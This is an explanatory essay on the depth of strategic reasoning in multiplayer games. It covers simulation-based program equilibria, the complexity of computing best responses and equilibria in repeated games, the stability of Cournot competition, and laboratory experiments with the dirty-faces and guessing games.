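| 4 | 39 s | 0.57 s | 223 s | 17 s |
| 5 | 603 s | 0.60 s | 2,480 s | 18 s |

Both programs found plans with the same expected value, so using counts did not make the plans worse. The best earlier method could handle five agents in total. Sonu, Chen and Doshi planned three steps ahead in a problem with more than 1,000 protestors in about four and a half hours, by using counts and considering only a sample of the observations the police might make.

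Anonymity does little to reduce the computation that other factors require. With five protestors, looking three steps ahead instead of two still raises the computation time from 0.6 to 18 seconds. The protestors in these tests also solve ordinary POMDPs, without reasoning about anyone else's beliefs, so the tests show how computation time grows with the number of agents at a fixed number of levels.

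### Programs that simulate each other

Computer programs could predict one another more directly, by running each other's code. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other programs before it chooses an action. Two programs that always simulate each other would never finish, because each simulation would start another. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from a solution that Oesterheld proposed in 2019. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program cooperates without simulating with a small probability e. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies the simulated action. Cooperating without simulating ends the chain, much as level 0 does, but at a random depth. With two such programs and e = 0.1, computing one program's action takes ten runs on average, including its own.

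With n players, the obvious extension is for each program to simulate all n − 1 others with probability 1 − e. On average, one run then leads directly to (n − 1)(1 − e) more. If this number is below 1, the expected total is

1 / [1 − (n − 1)(1 − e)],

and otherwise it is infinite. With three players, e must be greater than one half. At exactly one half, the process is certain to finish, but the expected number of runs is infinite. Below one half, it may never finish at all. Cooper and colleagues show that the probability of finishing is at most e/(1 − e), which is only one in nine for e = 0.1. A larger e solves the problem at the price of making the programs careless. Ten programs would have to act without looking at the others more than 89 per cent of the time, so they would usually miss a defection.

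Simulating only one other player, chosen at random, limits the number of runs and is sometimes enough. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each program copies the player it simulates. Cooperation is then an equilibrium if e is at most one third, because a defection eventually leads the others to defect, which hurts everyone. The method fails when the punishment must target a particular player. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 started it or was punishing player 3.

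The solution is for each program to choose its depth before it simulates anyone. In the version with shared randomness, all the programs read the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program's depth, T, is how many numbers come before the first one below e. With e = 0.1 and a list that starts 0.62, 0.35, 0.80, 0.04, T is 3. If T is 0, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, itself included, at every depth from 0 to T − 1, by giving them the same list with some numbers removed from the front. It treats the results as the earlier rounds of a repeated game and chooses its action in response. No simulation can go deeper than T, so the process finishes with probability 1.

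The programs finish, but they can take a long time. Each program at depth T runs all n programs at every smaller depth, and those runs do the same, which makes (n + 1)ᵀ runs in total. With three programs, that is 64 runs for T = 3 and 262,144 for T = 9, the average when e = 0.1. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected running time is infinite if at least two of the programs have an e below one half. But only n of the simulations at each depth are different, so storing their results reduces 64 runs to 10 and 262,144 to 28, and makes the expected running time finite.

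The programs can also finish without shared randomness. Each one draws its own list and controls the lists it gives to the programs it simulates, so the depth still falls at every step, and storing the results still keeps the expected running time finite. The shared list serves to coordinate the players' responses, which lets Cooper and colleagues support any feasible outcome that gives every player more than the others could limit that player to.

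Cooper and colleagues show why shared randomness matters with a game in which three pirates share 30 gold pieces. Each gets 10 if all cooperate, while a lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but a single pirate who hires one can't stop a defector. So the other two pirates must both notice a defection at the same time. With a shared list of random numbers, they reason to the same depth and respond together. With separate lists, one may look back far enough to see the defection while the other does not, and a pirate who defects three quarters of the time comes out ahead. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation can't keep all three pirates cooperating in equilibrium unless they punish a defection by refusing to finish.

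## What if the level applies to a whole strategy for the repeated game?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that reasons about one round at a time always defects at every level above 0. If it instead chooses a strategy for the whole game, it may do better to cooperate, because it can lose more in later rounds than it gains by defecting in one.

In Gill and Rosokha's version, a player who defects while the other cooperates earns 50, and the other gets 12. If both defect, each earns 25. Mutual cooperation pays each player 32, 40 or 48, depending on the group. After every round there is a 75 per cent chance of another, so a game lasts four rounds on average.

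Compare always defect and Grim with tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous action. If mutual cooperation pays 32, the expected totals for a game are:

| Own strategy | Partner always defects | Partner uses Grim | Partner uses tit for tat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 100 | 125 | 125 | 116.7 |
| Grim | 87 | 128 | 128 | 114.3 |
| Tit for tat | 87 | 128 | 128 | 114.3 |

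Compared with cooperating, always defecting against Grim gains 18 points in the first round and loses 7 in each later round, with three later rounds on average. If level 0 picks one of the three strategies at random, level 1's expected payoffs are those in the last column, and always defecting is its best choice by a narrow margin. If mutual cooperation yields 48 points per round, each 128 becomes 192, the average for Grim and tit for tat rises to 157, and level 1 prefers to cooperate.

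The answer also depends on which strategies are on the list. When mutual cooperation earns 32 per round, the best reply to tit for tat is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns about 135 in total. Always cooperating is better only if the chance of another round exceeds 90 per cent. Many learning programs never find such replies. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013), in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, note that most algorithms for repeated games settle on behaviour that ignores the history, as if they faced new opponents every round, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means always defecting.

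### Measuring levels from strategies and beliefs

Gill and Rosokha's data come from 394 students at Purdue University, who each played 25 games with randomly changing partners. At the start of each game, a student chose one of ten strategies, and a computer played it round by round. The strategies were always cooperate, always defect, a random choice in every round, three versions of Grim, and four versions of tit for tat. Before the first game, the students played ten practice games against themselves and spent five minutes testing pairs of strategies against each other.

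In the first and last games, the students also said how many times out of 100 they thought the partner would choose each strategy. They started with 400 points and lost 0.02 times the square of the error on each strategy. A student who answered 10 for all ten strategies would earn 220 points whatever the partner chose. A student who put 100 on one strategy would earn 400 points if the partner chose it and nothing otherwise. In the first game, the students did not know about this question until they had chosen their strategies, so it could not influence their choice.

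Gill and Rosokha need the beliefs because they often can't infer a student's level from the strategy alone. When cooperation pays 32, always defecting is the best reply both to a random choice from the list (level 1) and to a partner who always defects (level 2). One student who chose it was certain that the partner would always defect, which fits level 2. Another thought the partner was equally likely to always defect or to play a strict form of tit for tat, which fits neither level.

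In Gill and Rosokha's model, a level-1 player has beliefs close to level 0's even split across the ten strategies, and chooses a strategy close to the best reply to those beliefs. A level-2 player has beliefs close to some distribution over the strategies that a level-1 player might choose, and also chooses a strategy close to the best reply. "Close" means losing no more than a certain proportion of the payoff, the tolerance. Few students fit either level when the tolerance is almost zero, and all of them fit both when it is very large. Gill and Rosokha pick the tolerance at which the most students fit exactly one level, which is about 11 per cent for the first game and 12 per cent for the last.

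| Fits | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

They also divide the students who fit both levels, by lowering the tolerance until each student's beliefs fit only one. This puts 41.6 per cent at level 1 and 27.7 per cent at level 2 in the first game, and 28.9 per cent at level 1 and 37.1 per cent at level 2 in the last. The more common level in the first game therefore depends on the method, but the shift towards level 2 appears with both methods.

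Cognitive ability, which Gill and Rosokha measured with an 11-item test of visual patterns, also predicts the level. Among students who fit exactly one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. Students were also 22 points more likely to be at level 2 in the last game than in the first. If every student is assigned to one of the two levels, however poor the fit, these differences shrink to 4.5 and 13.6 points but remain statistically significant. Gill and Rosokha found no evidence that more able students gained more from experience.

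A higher level did not mean more cooperation or less. In the first game, using the wider classification, 84 per cent of level-2 students always defected when cooperation paid 32, but when it paid 48, none chose a strategy that defects in the first round. An exact level-2 player would have defected in the first round at 48, because the exact level-1 choice is then a lenient version of Grim, which defects for good only after two defections in a row. A partner can defect once without punishment and earn 194 instead of 192. That gain is well within the error tolerance, so students could miss it and still count as level 2.

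Ordinary learning could also explain why levels rose with experience. Students saw their partners' moves, so someone who kept meeting defectors could learn to expect defection without reasoning about why. If that student then always defected, the model would count this as level 2. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, so a student who reasoned their way to the equilibrium would look the same. The number of students in groups with close to even beliefs fell from 187 to 113 between the first and last games, which fits both deeper reasoning and ordinary learning.

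The study also can't show that people stop at level 2, because Gill and Rosokha left out higher levels. They thought the calculations would be implausibly demanding with ten strategies. They would therefore have to classify a level-3 student as level 2, level 1 or neither.

The game has only two players. With three, a strategy would also have to specify what to do when one of the others defects and the other cooperates. Tit for tat could mean defecting after any defection, only after both others defect, or only after a particular player defects. Even a rule based only on the others' last actions needs a first action and a reply to each combination of those actions. There are 8 such rules with one opponent, 32 with two and 512 with three.

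The researchers would also have to ask about more than ten probabilities, because two opponents can choose from ten strategies in 100 ways, or 55 if it doesn't matter who chooses which. Asking about each opponent separately would be enough only if students thought the two choices were independent. The researchers would also have to specify whether a level-2 player expects two level-1 opponents or one at level 1 and one at level 0.

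### Strategies as machines

More opponents also make it harder to find a single best response, even if the agent knows their exact strategies. To see why, we can write a strategy as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies an action, and the other players' actions determine the next state. Always defect needs one state. Grim and tit for tat need two, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and the lenient Grim needs three.

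An agent that knows its opponent's machine and sees every move always knows the machine's current state. It only has to find the best action for each state, taking into account which state that action leads to. With several opponents, it has to do this for every combination of their machines' states. If each of the n − 1 opponents has a machine with s states, there are up to s^(n−1) combinations.

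Suppose A, B and C each receive 12 points in every round and either keep them or put them in a pot. The pot grows by half and the players share it equally, so each contribution gives each player 6 points. There is again a 75 per cent chance of another round. B copies A's last move, and C copies B's. B's and C's machines each have two states, so the joint machine has four.

Contributing lowers A's payoff by 6 points in the current round. It leads B to contribute in the next round, which is worth 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 points to A, less than A gave up. But C copies B a round later, which is worth another 3.4 points, so A should contribute. A would not discover this by studying only B's machine, or only C's, which doesn't respond to A. The table gives A's expected total in each joint state, assuming that A contributes in all later rounds.

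| Coming moves of B and C | A contributes now | A keeps the points now |
|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| B contributes, C keeps | 66.0 | 64.1 |
| B keeps, C contributes | 61.5 | 59.6 |
| Both keep | 55.5 | 53.6 |

Four states are easy to check by hand, but the number soon grows:

| Players | 2 states each | 3 states each | 10 states each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 100 |
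| 5 | 16 | 81 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 512 | 19,683 | 1 billion |

Gilboa (1988) proved in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games* that adding players makes the problem harder in a way that adding states does not. If the number of players is fixed, an agent can find a best-response machine in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. With three players, for example, doubling the states of each opponent's machine quadruples the states of their joint machine. If the number of players can vary, Gilboa calls the problem "difficult". This difficulty arises at level 1, before the agent has to consider anyone else's reasoning.

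Higher levels don't necessarily require players to track many more states. Suppose three players all know one another's level-0 machines, which have two states each. At every level, the players only need to track these three machines, which have eight combinations of states. A level-1 strategy for B depends on the states of A's and C's level-0 machines, so it has up to four states, and so does C's. Multiplying the states of the other players' strategies would give a level-2 player A up to 16 joint states, and a level-3 player up to 256. But B and C both track A's level-0 machine, and since they see the same moves, they always agree about its state, so many of those joint states can't occur. In general, n players whose machines have s states each need to track at most sⁿ combinations. As with stored strategies in the previous section, this works only if everyone starts from the same idea of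 level 0.

The agent's problem is harder if it doesn't know which machine it faces. Level 1 in Gill and Rosokha's model doesn't know, because level 0 picks a strategy at random. The agent could defect once to find out, but if the partner uses Grim, the test ends cooperation for good. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, shows that finding a best response under this uncertainty is difficult even with two players. The problem becomes polynomial again if the number of machines the opponent might be using is known in advance. Gill and Rosokha's students had an easier task still, since they only had to compare the ten strategies on the list.

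Finding a best response can also be harder than carrying it out. Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, point out that every strategy a finite automaton can follow has a best response that another finite automaton can follow. But finding that response may be too complex for any finite automaton and require a general-purpose computer.

### Why equilibrium is not a shortcut

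An agent could try to avoid all this by computing an equilibrium and playing its part. Repeated games seem to make that easy because, by the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. The players agree on a schedule of actions, and if anyone departs from it, the others punish that player from then on. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a strong version of the theorem for two players, and for larger groups under an extra condition on the payoffs.

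To use this method, the players have to know how to punish each other. With two players that is easy, because the punisher can treat the game as zero-sum, and zero-sum games can be solved quickly. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, turn the folk theorem into a polynomial-time method for two players who care about their average payoff, and the strategies it produces are finite-state machines.

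With three players, two have to punish the third together, and each has to randomise independently. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) shows that working out how low they can push the third player's payoff is NP-hard. The proof uses a game based on colouring a network. Players 1 and 2 each name a point in the network and one of three colours. Player 3 guesses which point one of them has named, and wins 1 if the guess is right. Player 3 also wins if the other two give one point two different colours or give two linked points the same colour.

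If a network of 100 points can be coloured so that no two linked points match, players 1 and 2 can limit player 3 to a 1 per cent chance of winning. If it can't, player 3 can always secure a chance of at least 1.0033 per cent. Anyone who could calculate the limit precisely enough could therefore work out whether the colouring exists, a problem known to be hard.

Players could still find an equilibrium without knowing the harshest punishment, so Borgs and colleagues prove a second result. They take any two-player game and add a third player, the "kibitzer", who names one of the original players and an action that player might have taken instead. The named player pays the kibitzer whatever the switch would have gained, or receives from the kibitzer whatever it would have lost. Suppose the original players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 point from player 2 if the coins match and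 loses 1 point to player 2 if they don't. If both always show heads, the kibitzer can name player 2 and tails, and collect 2 points every round. The kibitzer can make a profitable suggestion unless both players show heads half the time, which is the equilibrium of the original game.

The payoffs in this game always add up to zero and every player can guarantee at least zero, so repetition creates no surplus with which to reward anyone. In every round that can occur in equilibrium, the original two players must play an equilibrium of their one-shot game. Finding an equilibrium of a three-player repeated game is therefore at least as hard as finding one of a two-player one-shot game. That problem is among the hardest in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but appear hard to solve. Approximate equilibria are no easier to find if the required precision rises in step with the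 size of the game.

Some games don't have this problem. Roth, Balcan and colleagues (2009), in *On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games*, give an efficient way to approximate an equilibrium for any number of players if they take turns moving. Borgs and colleagues can efficiently approximate the harshest punishments when players have few actions and care only about how many others take each one. But finding the harshest punishment is still NP-hard in three-player games where everyone has the same role. Settling for less than equilibrium may not help either. Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Intractability of Not Worst Responding*, find that even a minimal guarantee of rational behaviour for every player can be intractable, though their result isn't about repeated games.

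Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues but dispute its conclusion. They argue that if we care about computing time because real players have limited computing power, we should also limit the computing power of players who might deviate. They allow only strategies that run in polynomial time, but they let players remember secrets from earlier rounds. If secure public-key encryption also exists, they can then find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

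Their players follow a fixed schedule until someone deviates. The others then exchange encryption keys through their moves, with some actions standing for 0 and the rest for 1. One of them uses the keys to send the others a secret random number. The deviator sees every move but can't decode the message in time. The punishers use the secret number to coordinate their random choices, which lets them act as a single opponent and makes the calculation as easy as with two players. Cooper and colleagues' pirates needed shared random numbers for a similar reason.

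Punishing forever may hurt the punishers too, which would make the threat empty. Halpern and colleagues therefore give a second version in which the punishment ends after a while and the players keep changing their keys, so a player gains little by breaking one key.

Their method is fast when the number of players is fixed, the same condition as in Gilboa's result. The schedule can be as long as nᶜ rounds times a factor for precision, where c is the number of players and n is the number of actions each can take. With ten actions, nᶜ is 1,000 for three players and 10 billion for ten. The result is also more useful for software than for people, because people in a laboratory game are unlikely to exchange encryption keys through their moves.

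Even with a fast method for finding an equilibrium, the agent would have to guess which one the others will play. In Gill and Rosokha's game, Grim and always defect are both equilibrium strategies. When cooperation pays 32, a player who chooses Grim earns 128 if the partner also chooses it. If the partner always defects, Grim earns 87 and always defecting earns 100. The player therefore needs a belief about the partner to choose between the two strategies. The choice is harder still because, by the folk theorem, the game has many other equilibria.

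## Does deeper reasoning bring a group closer to equilibrium?

In some games, an agent that can't compute an equilibrium can get closer to one by reasoning a few levels deeper. In the two-thirds guessing game, for example, each level's guess is closer to the equilibrium of 0 than the one before. If the levels in a game like this settle on one action, that action is a best response to everyone else choosing it, so the group has reached an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors the levels never settle, because the best responses form a cycle. In some other games, whether they settle depends on the number of players.

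### Firms choosing how much to produce

In a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, several firms sell the same product. Each decides how much to make, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose that each extra unit lowers the price by 1, and that with almost no output the price would exceed the cost of making a unit by 12. A firm that produces q while the others together produce Q makes a profit of

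q × (12 − q − Q).

This is largest at q = 6 − Q/2, so a firm cuts its output by half a unit for every unit the others add. A level-k firm expects each of the n − 1 others to produce q(k − 1), and therefore produces

q(k) = 6 − (n − 1) × q(k − 1) / 2,

or nothing if the result is negative. In equilibrium each firm produces 12/(n + 1). If level 0 produces 2, the higher levels produce:

| Level | 2 firms | 3 firms | 4 firms |
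|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 3.88 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 4.06 | 4 | 5.44 |
| 6 | 3.97 | 2 | 0 |
| Equilibrium | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |

If each of the other firms produces one more unit, a firm's best response falls by (n − 1)/2 units, so each level of reasoning multiplies the distance from equilibrium by −(n − 1)/2. With two firms this factor is −1/2, and the distance halves at every level. With three it is −1, and every level misses the equilibrium by exactly one unit. With four it is −1.5, and the distance grows by half at each level until output reaches zero at level 6. At level 5, the four firms produce so much that they sell below cost. Above level 6, each firm's output alternates between 6 units and 0. Four firms that don't reason at all come closer to equilibrium than four firms at any higher level.

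Theocharis (1960) studied firms that play repeatedly, each expecting the others to repeat their last output. The equilibrium is then stable with two firms but not with more. Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) describe this as the first result on the stability of Cournot's model, though Tord Palander had made much the same argument in the 1930s. Theocharis's firms reason at level 1, with the previous round as the anchor. The rows of the table show their output in successive rounds.

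Level-2 firms skip every other row. Two of them approach equilibrium faster than two level-1 firms, because they cut the distance to a quarter in each round. Three of them produce 2 each in every round, although each expects the others to produce 4 each. Four of them move away from equilibrium faster than four level-1 firms. Each firm's output goes from 2 to 1.5, then 0.38, then 0, and stays there because each expects the others to produce 6 each.

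The result also depends on all the firms reasoning the same way. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) mixes firms that respond to the last round with firms that play their equilibrium output or predict the others correctly, and treats Theocharis's threshold of three firms as a special case. In the example above, suppose two of the four firms always produce 2.4. If the other two respond to the last round, they react only to each other's changes, so the slope is −1/2 again and they converge. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) finds that if firms use different decision rules, adding competitors may even make the equilibrium stable under a wider range of conditions.

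Agents in the cognitive hierarchy also expect a mix of lower levels. With four firms and τ = 1.5, levels 0 to 5 produce 2, 3, 2.1, 2.33, 2.36 and 2.36. The swings die out because a high-level firm's beliefs barely change when it adds another level. The growing swings in the table come from the assumption that everyone else is exactly one level below.

### Guessing when your own number counts

The guesses calculated so far for the two-thirds game ignored the effect of a player's own number on the average. In a small group, this effect matters. Let x be the player's guess, y the average guess it expects from the others, and p the multiplier. The target is

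p × [x + (n − 1)y] / n.

If the payoff falls with the distance from the target, the player wants its guess to equal the target. Solving for x gives

x = y × p(n − 1)/(n − p).

For p = 2/3, the factor that multiplies y is 0.5 with two players and rises towards 0.667 as the group grows.

| Players | Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 0.571 | 28.6 | 16.3 | 9.3 |
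| 18 | 0.654 | 32.7 | 21.4 | 14.0 |
| Very many | 0.667 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 14.8 |

Each level of reasoning lowers the guess by less in a larger group. A pair needs six levels to get below 1, a group of three needs seven, and a very large group needs ten. But each level multiplies the guess by a factor below 1 for any number of players, so every level brings the group closer to equilibrium. The guessers respond to an average, which doesn't grow when more people join, whereas Cournot's firms respond to a total, which does.

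The correction also matters for measuring levels. A researcher who applied the large-group formula to a pair would misclassify a level-3 guess of 6.3 as level 5.

Chan (2007), in *Iterative Rationality in the Dirty Faces Game*, notes that a winner-takes-all prize for the closest guess and a payoff based on distance lead to the same equilibrium, but the best responses along the way differ. With the prize and only two players, the lower number always wins. If the guesses are 30 and 50, for example, the target is 26.7, which is closer to 30. A player who guesses 0 can't lose, whatever the other does, so a level-1 player goes straight to equilibrium.

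With more players, many guesses may win. If two opponents both guess 50, the third player wins with any lower number. If everyone else in a group of 18 guesses 50, any number between 14 and 50 wins. The player wins the same prize with any of these numbers, so the usual sequence of level-k guesses also assumes that players aim for the target itself.

### Puzzles that need more steps in larger groups

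In Littlewood's 1953 puzzle, three women with dirty faces sit in a railway carriage laughing, until one realises that the others must be laughing at her too. Economists have turned this into a game. Each player has a clean or a dirty face and can see every face but their own. If at least one face is dirty, the experimenter announces this. In each period, each player either waits or claims to have a dirty face, and the game ends as soon as someone makes a claim. Waiting earns nothing, a correct claim earns money, and a wrong claim loses more than a correct one earns, so guessing is unprofitable.

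With three players, A, B and C, there are three cases:

- **Only A is dirty.** A sees two clean faces, so the announcement must refer to A. A claims in period 1.
- **A and B are dirty.** A sees that B is dirty and C is clean. If A were clean, B would see two clean faces and claim in period 1. B waits, so A must be dirty and claims in period 2. B reasons in the same way.
- **All three are dirty.** If A were clean, B and C would be in the second case and would claim in period 2. Both wait, so A claims in period 3, as do B and C.

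The third case requires A to think about what B would have concluded from C's decision to wait in period 1. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (Lin, 2022) extends the argument to any number of players by induction. A player who sees m dirty faces needs m + 1 steps of reasoning and claims in period m + 1.

In the dirty-faces game, a level-1 player thinks the others choose at random, so it learns nothing when they wait. It claims to have a dirty face only if it sees no other dirty face. Under the standard level-k rule, a level-2 player can also solve the puzzle when two faces are dirty, and a level-3 player when three are. A group of level-2 players therefore plays the equilibrium when one or two faces are dirty, but if three are dirty, everyone waits until the game ends. In the guessing game, a second step of reasoning always brings the group closer to equilibrium,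 but in the dirty-faces game it doesn't help when the puzzle needs three steps. Each extra player raises the maximum number of steps a puzzle can need by one.

A player can also lose money by reasoning more deeply than the others. Suppose A and B are dirty but reason at level 1, while C is clean and reasons at level 3. A and B each see a dirty face, so they keep waiting. In period 3, C wrongly concludes that all three are dirty and pays the penalty.

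### Dirty faces in the laboratory

Weber (2001) ran the first experiment on this game in *Behavior and Learning in the “Dirty Faces” Game*, with students from Caltech and the University of California, Los Angeles. In pairs with one dirty face, 87 per cent of choices were correct, but when both faces were dirty, only 53 per cent were correct in the second period. Groups matched the theory less often than individuals did, because one mistake takes the whole group off the predicted path.

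Chan, who worked with Ralph Bayer, found a flaw in Weber's design. A correct claim paid the same in every period, so a player who knew the answer lost nothing by waiting if the partner was going to wait too. The partner could then learn nothing from the delay, and was right not to claim. So some behaviour that looked like a failure to reason could have been part of another equilibrium. Chan cut all payoffs by 20 per cent each period, which leaves only one equilibrium. The results for pairs hardly changed, at 86 and 56 per cent.

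In Chan's experiment, 90 students at the University of Adelaide, 42 in pairs and 48 in groups of three, played 14 games with the same partners. Each face had a two-thirds chance of being dirty. In the first period, a correct claim earned 100 points and a wrong one lost 400. The table shows how often the students followed the theory after learning that at least one face was dirty.

| Dirty faces the player saw | Steps needed | Pairs | Groups of three |
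|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 94% | 92% |
| 1 | 2 | 62% | 52% |
| 2 | 3 | – | 55% |

Almost everyone managed one step, and far fewer managed two. The third step appears no harder than the second, and Chan suggests that people who can take two steps may be able to take all the remaining ones. But the 55 per cent includes players who waited correctly until someone else ended the game, and so never had to take the third step. When Lin separates the same data by period, only about a third of players take the third step.

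Group size made no clear difference when one step was enough. When two steps were necessary, pairs did better than groups of three (p = 0.006). That test treats 671 decisions as independent, although they came from 37 groups whose members played together throughout, so it overstates the certainty of the result. Group size still mattered in Chan's regression, which allows for repeated choices by the same people and groups. Students in groups of three were also more likely to lose money overall (eight of 48, compared with one of 42 in pairs).

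Chan's explanation is that players in a larger group are more likely to doubt that everyone else is reasoning correctly. This doesn't quite fit the two-step case. If A sees that B is dirty and C is clean, A only has to trust B's reasoning, as in a pair, because C's choice reveals nothing about A's face. Doubts about C should matter only if A fails to notice this. The extra player may instead make it harder to see whose choice matters.

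The students in pairs also had little reason for doubt. Players who saw a clean face claimed at once 94 per cent of the time, and 21 per cent of those who saw a dirty face did so by mistake. At these rates, a player who saw a dirty face and whose partner then waited had about a 97 per cent chance of being dirty. Claiming in period 2 would have earned about 66 points on average, and waiting earned nothing. Yet nearly four in ten players who reached that point waited. They either missed the inference or seriously underestimated their partners.

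The evidence is mixed on which of these was more important. Bayer and Chan (2009), in *The Dirty Faces Game Revisited*, compare Weber's game with the version that has only one equilibrium. In groups of three, the change made players follow the theory more often when they had to rely on one another's reasoning, but it made no difference in pairs. Bayer and Chan conclude that a considerable share of the deviations occurred because players weren't sure the others were rational. But Lin (2025), in a later version of the same paper, cites two experiments in which people still failed against perfectly rational computer opponents, which doubts about other people can't explain.

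Repetition helped only a little. Weber found some learning, and in Chan's pairs the success rate on two-step problems rose from 61 per cent in the first game to 67 per cent in the last. In groups of three, it rose from 44 to 56 per cent on two-step problems and from 44 to 46 per cent on three-step problems. The students learned their payoffs after each game, but the experimenters never told them whether their own face had been dirty, so someone who waited too long and earned zero might not have known that a claim would have paid.

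People's success also depends on whether they decide during the game or plan ahead. Lin tested this with 118 students at the University of California, Irvine, who played 12 two-player games of up to five periods and changed partners at random. One group decided period by period, while the other chose a plan before the game began, such as "wait twice, then claim", which the computer carried out. The two versions are equivalent in standard game theory. In both, over 80 per cent of players who saw a clean face claimed at once. Among those who saw a dirty face and got past period 1, 60.0 per cent of the period-by-period group claimed in period 2, compared with 22.3 per cent of the planning group. In the planning group, 36.7 per cent chose never to claim.

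Lin explains part of the gap with a cognitive hierarchy in which players update their beliefs during the game. Level 0 chooses at random, so in period 1 it waits half the time in the step-by-step version. In the planning version it picks one of six plans and waits five sixths of the time, so a partner's decision to wait is weaker evidence of reasoning. For example, a level-2 player who sees a dirty face might think that 40 per cent of partners are at level 0 and start with a two-thirds chance of being dirty. After the partner waits once, that chance rises to 89 per cent in the step-by-step version and 85 per cent in the planning version.

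The model did not reliably predict the gap. Lin used the Adelaide data to estimate the distribution of levels, then chose payoffs for which the model made contrasting predictions. With one set, it predicted that step-by-step players would claim in period 2 31 percentage points more often, and the difference was 30.8. With another, it predicted that they would claim 19 points less often, but they claimed 43 points more often. Lin also found signs that players who planned ahead did not account for how a partner's choice depends on what the partner sees.

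The difference may matter for other experiments on depth of reasoning. Gill and Rosokha's students also chose a complete strategy in advance and might have reasoned differently if they had played each round themselves. Lin's model predicts that the gap between the two versions grows with more than two players, but the Irvine experiment tested only pairs.

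## How deeply do groups of people reason when a game is repeated?

A dirty-faces puzzle needs a fixed number of steps of reasoning, so a player who stops early fails. In a guessing game, people can stop after any number of steps and still make a sensible guess. Repeating the guessing game shows whether they take more steps as they gain experience or just respond to the numbers they have seen.

Four groups, with 67 players in total, played Nagel's game with a multiplier of two thirds, and their first guesses averaged 36.7. The median was 33, which is the level-1 guess. Other guesses clustered around 22, the level-2 guess, and nobody chose 0.

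The guesses fell over the next three rounds, but people did not use more steps of reasoning. Nagel measured each guess from the previous round's average and found that two steps remained typical and few people took more than three.

### Ten rounds in groups of three

Four rounds may be too few for people to learn to think further ahead. In *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, Gill and Prowse (2016) had 780 students at the University of Arizona play ten rounds in fixed groups of three. In each round, every student chose a number, and the student whose number was closest to 70 per cent of the group's average won $6. Everyone then saw all three numbers.

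Before the game, the students took a 30-minute test of reasoning with visual patterns. Gill and Prowse classed students who scored in the top half of their session as high ability and the rest as low ability. They formed 75 groups of only high-ability students, 75 of only low-ability students and 110 mixed groups. The students knew which half each of their partners came from.

Ability made almost no difference to the first guess, which averaged 42.9 for high-ability students and 43.6 for the others. But by the last round, the average guess was 4.3 in the all-high groups and 8.2 in the all-low groups. In the last two rounds, all three players chose 0 in 29 per cent of cases in the all-high groups, 15 per cent in the mixed groups and 13 per cent in the all-low groups.

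To estimate the students' levels, Gill and Prowse use the group's last average as the anchor, as Nagel did. Some players in the model stay at one level from round 2 to round 10, while others gradually move up by one. The estimated share of each type gives these average levels:

| Students | Round 2 | All rounds | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ability, all-high group | 1.66 | 1.97 | 2.29 |
| Low ability, all-low group | 1.30 | 1.63 | 1.96 |
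| High ability, mixed group | 1.46 | 1.76 | 2.06 |
| Low ability, mixed group | 1.38 | 1.52 | 1.66 |

Over the whole game, the average guess fell by about 90 per cent in the all-high groups and 80 per cent in the all-low groups. The average level rose by at most two thirds of a step. If we measured from a fixed anchor of 50 instead, the last-round averages of 4.3 and 8.2 would correspond to levels 6.9 and 5.1.

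The model limits the increase because no player in it can move up more than one level. But Gill and Prowse also tried a version in which some players could move up two levels, and it fitted the data no better and gave similar averages.

A group that started at 43 and stayed at level 1 would reach 1.7 by round 10. The real groups fell more slowly, even though the model classifies most students as above level 1.

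Mistakes explain much of this gap. A player who aims for 3 can guess up to 97 too high but only 3 too low, so errors near the equilibrium mostly raise the average. No level of reasoning justifies choosing 100, but the students chose it in 106 of 7,800 decisions. In *Iterated dominance and iterated best response in experimental "p-beauty contests"*, Ho, Camerer and Weigelt (1998) attribute such choices to frustration or misguided attempts to win by pushing up the average. One high guess also raises the anchor that everyone else responds to in the next round.

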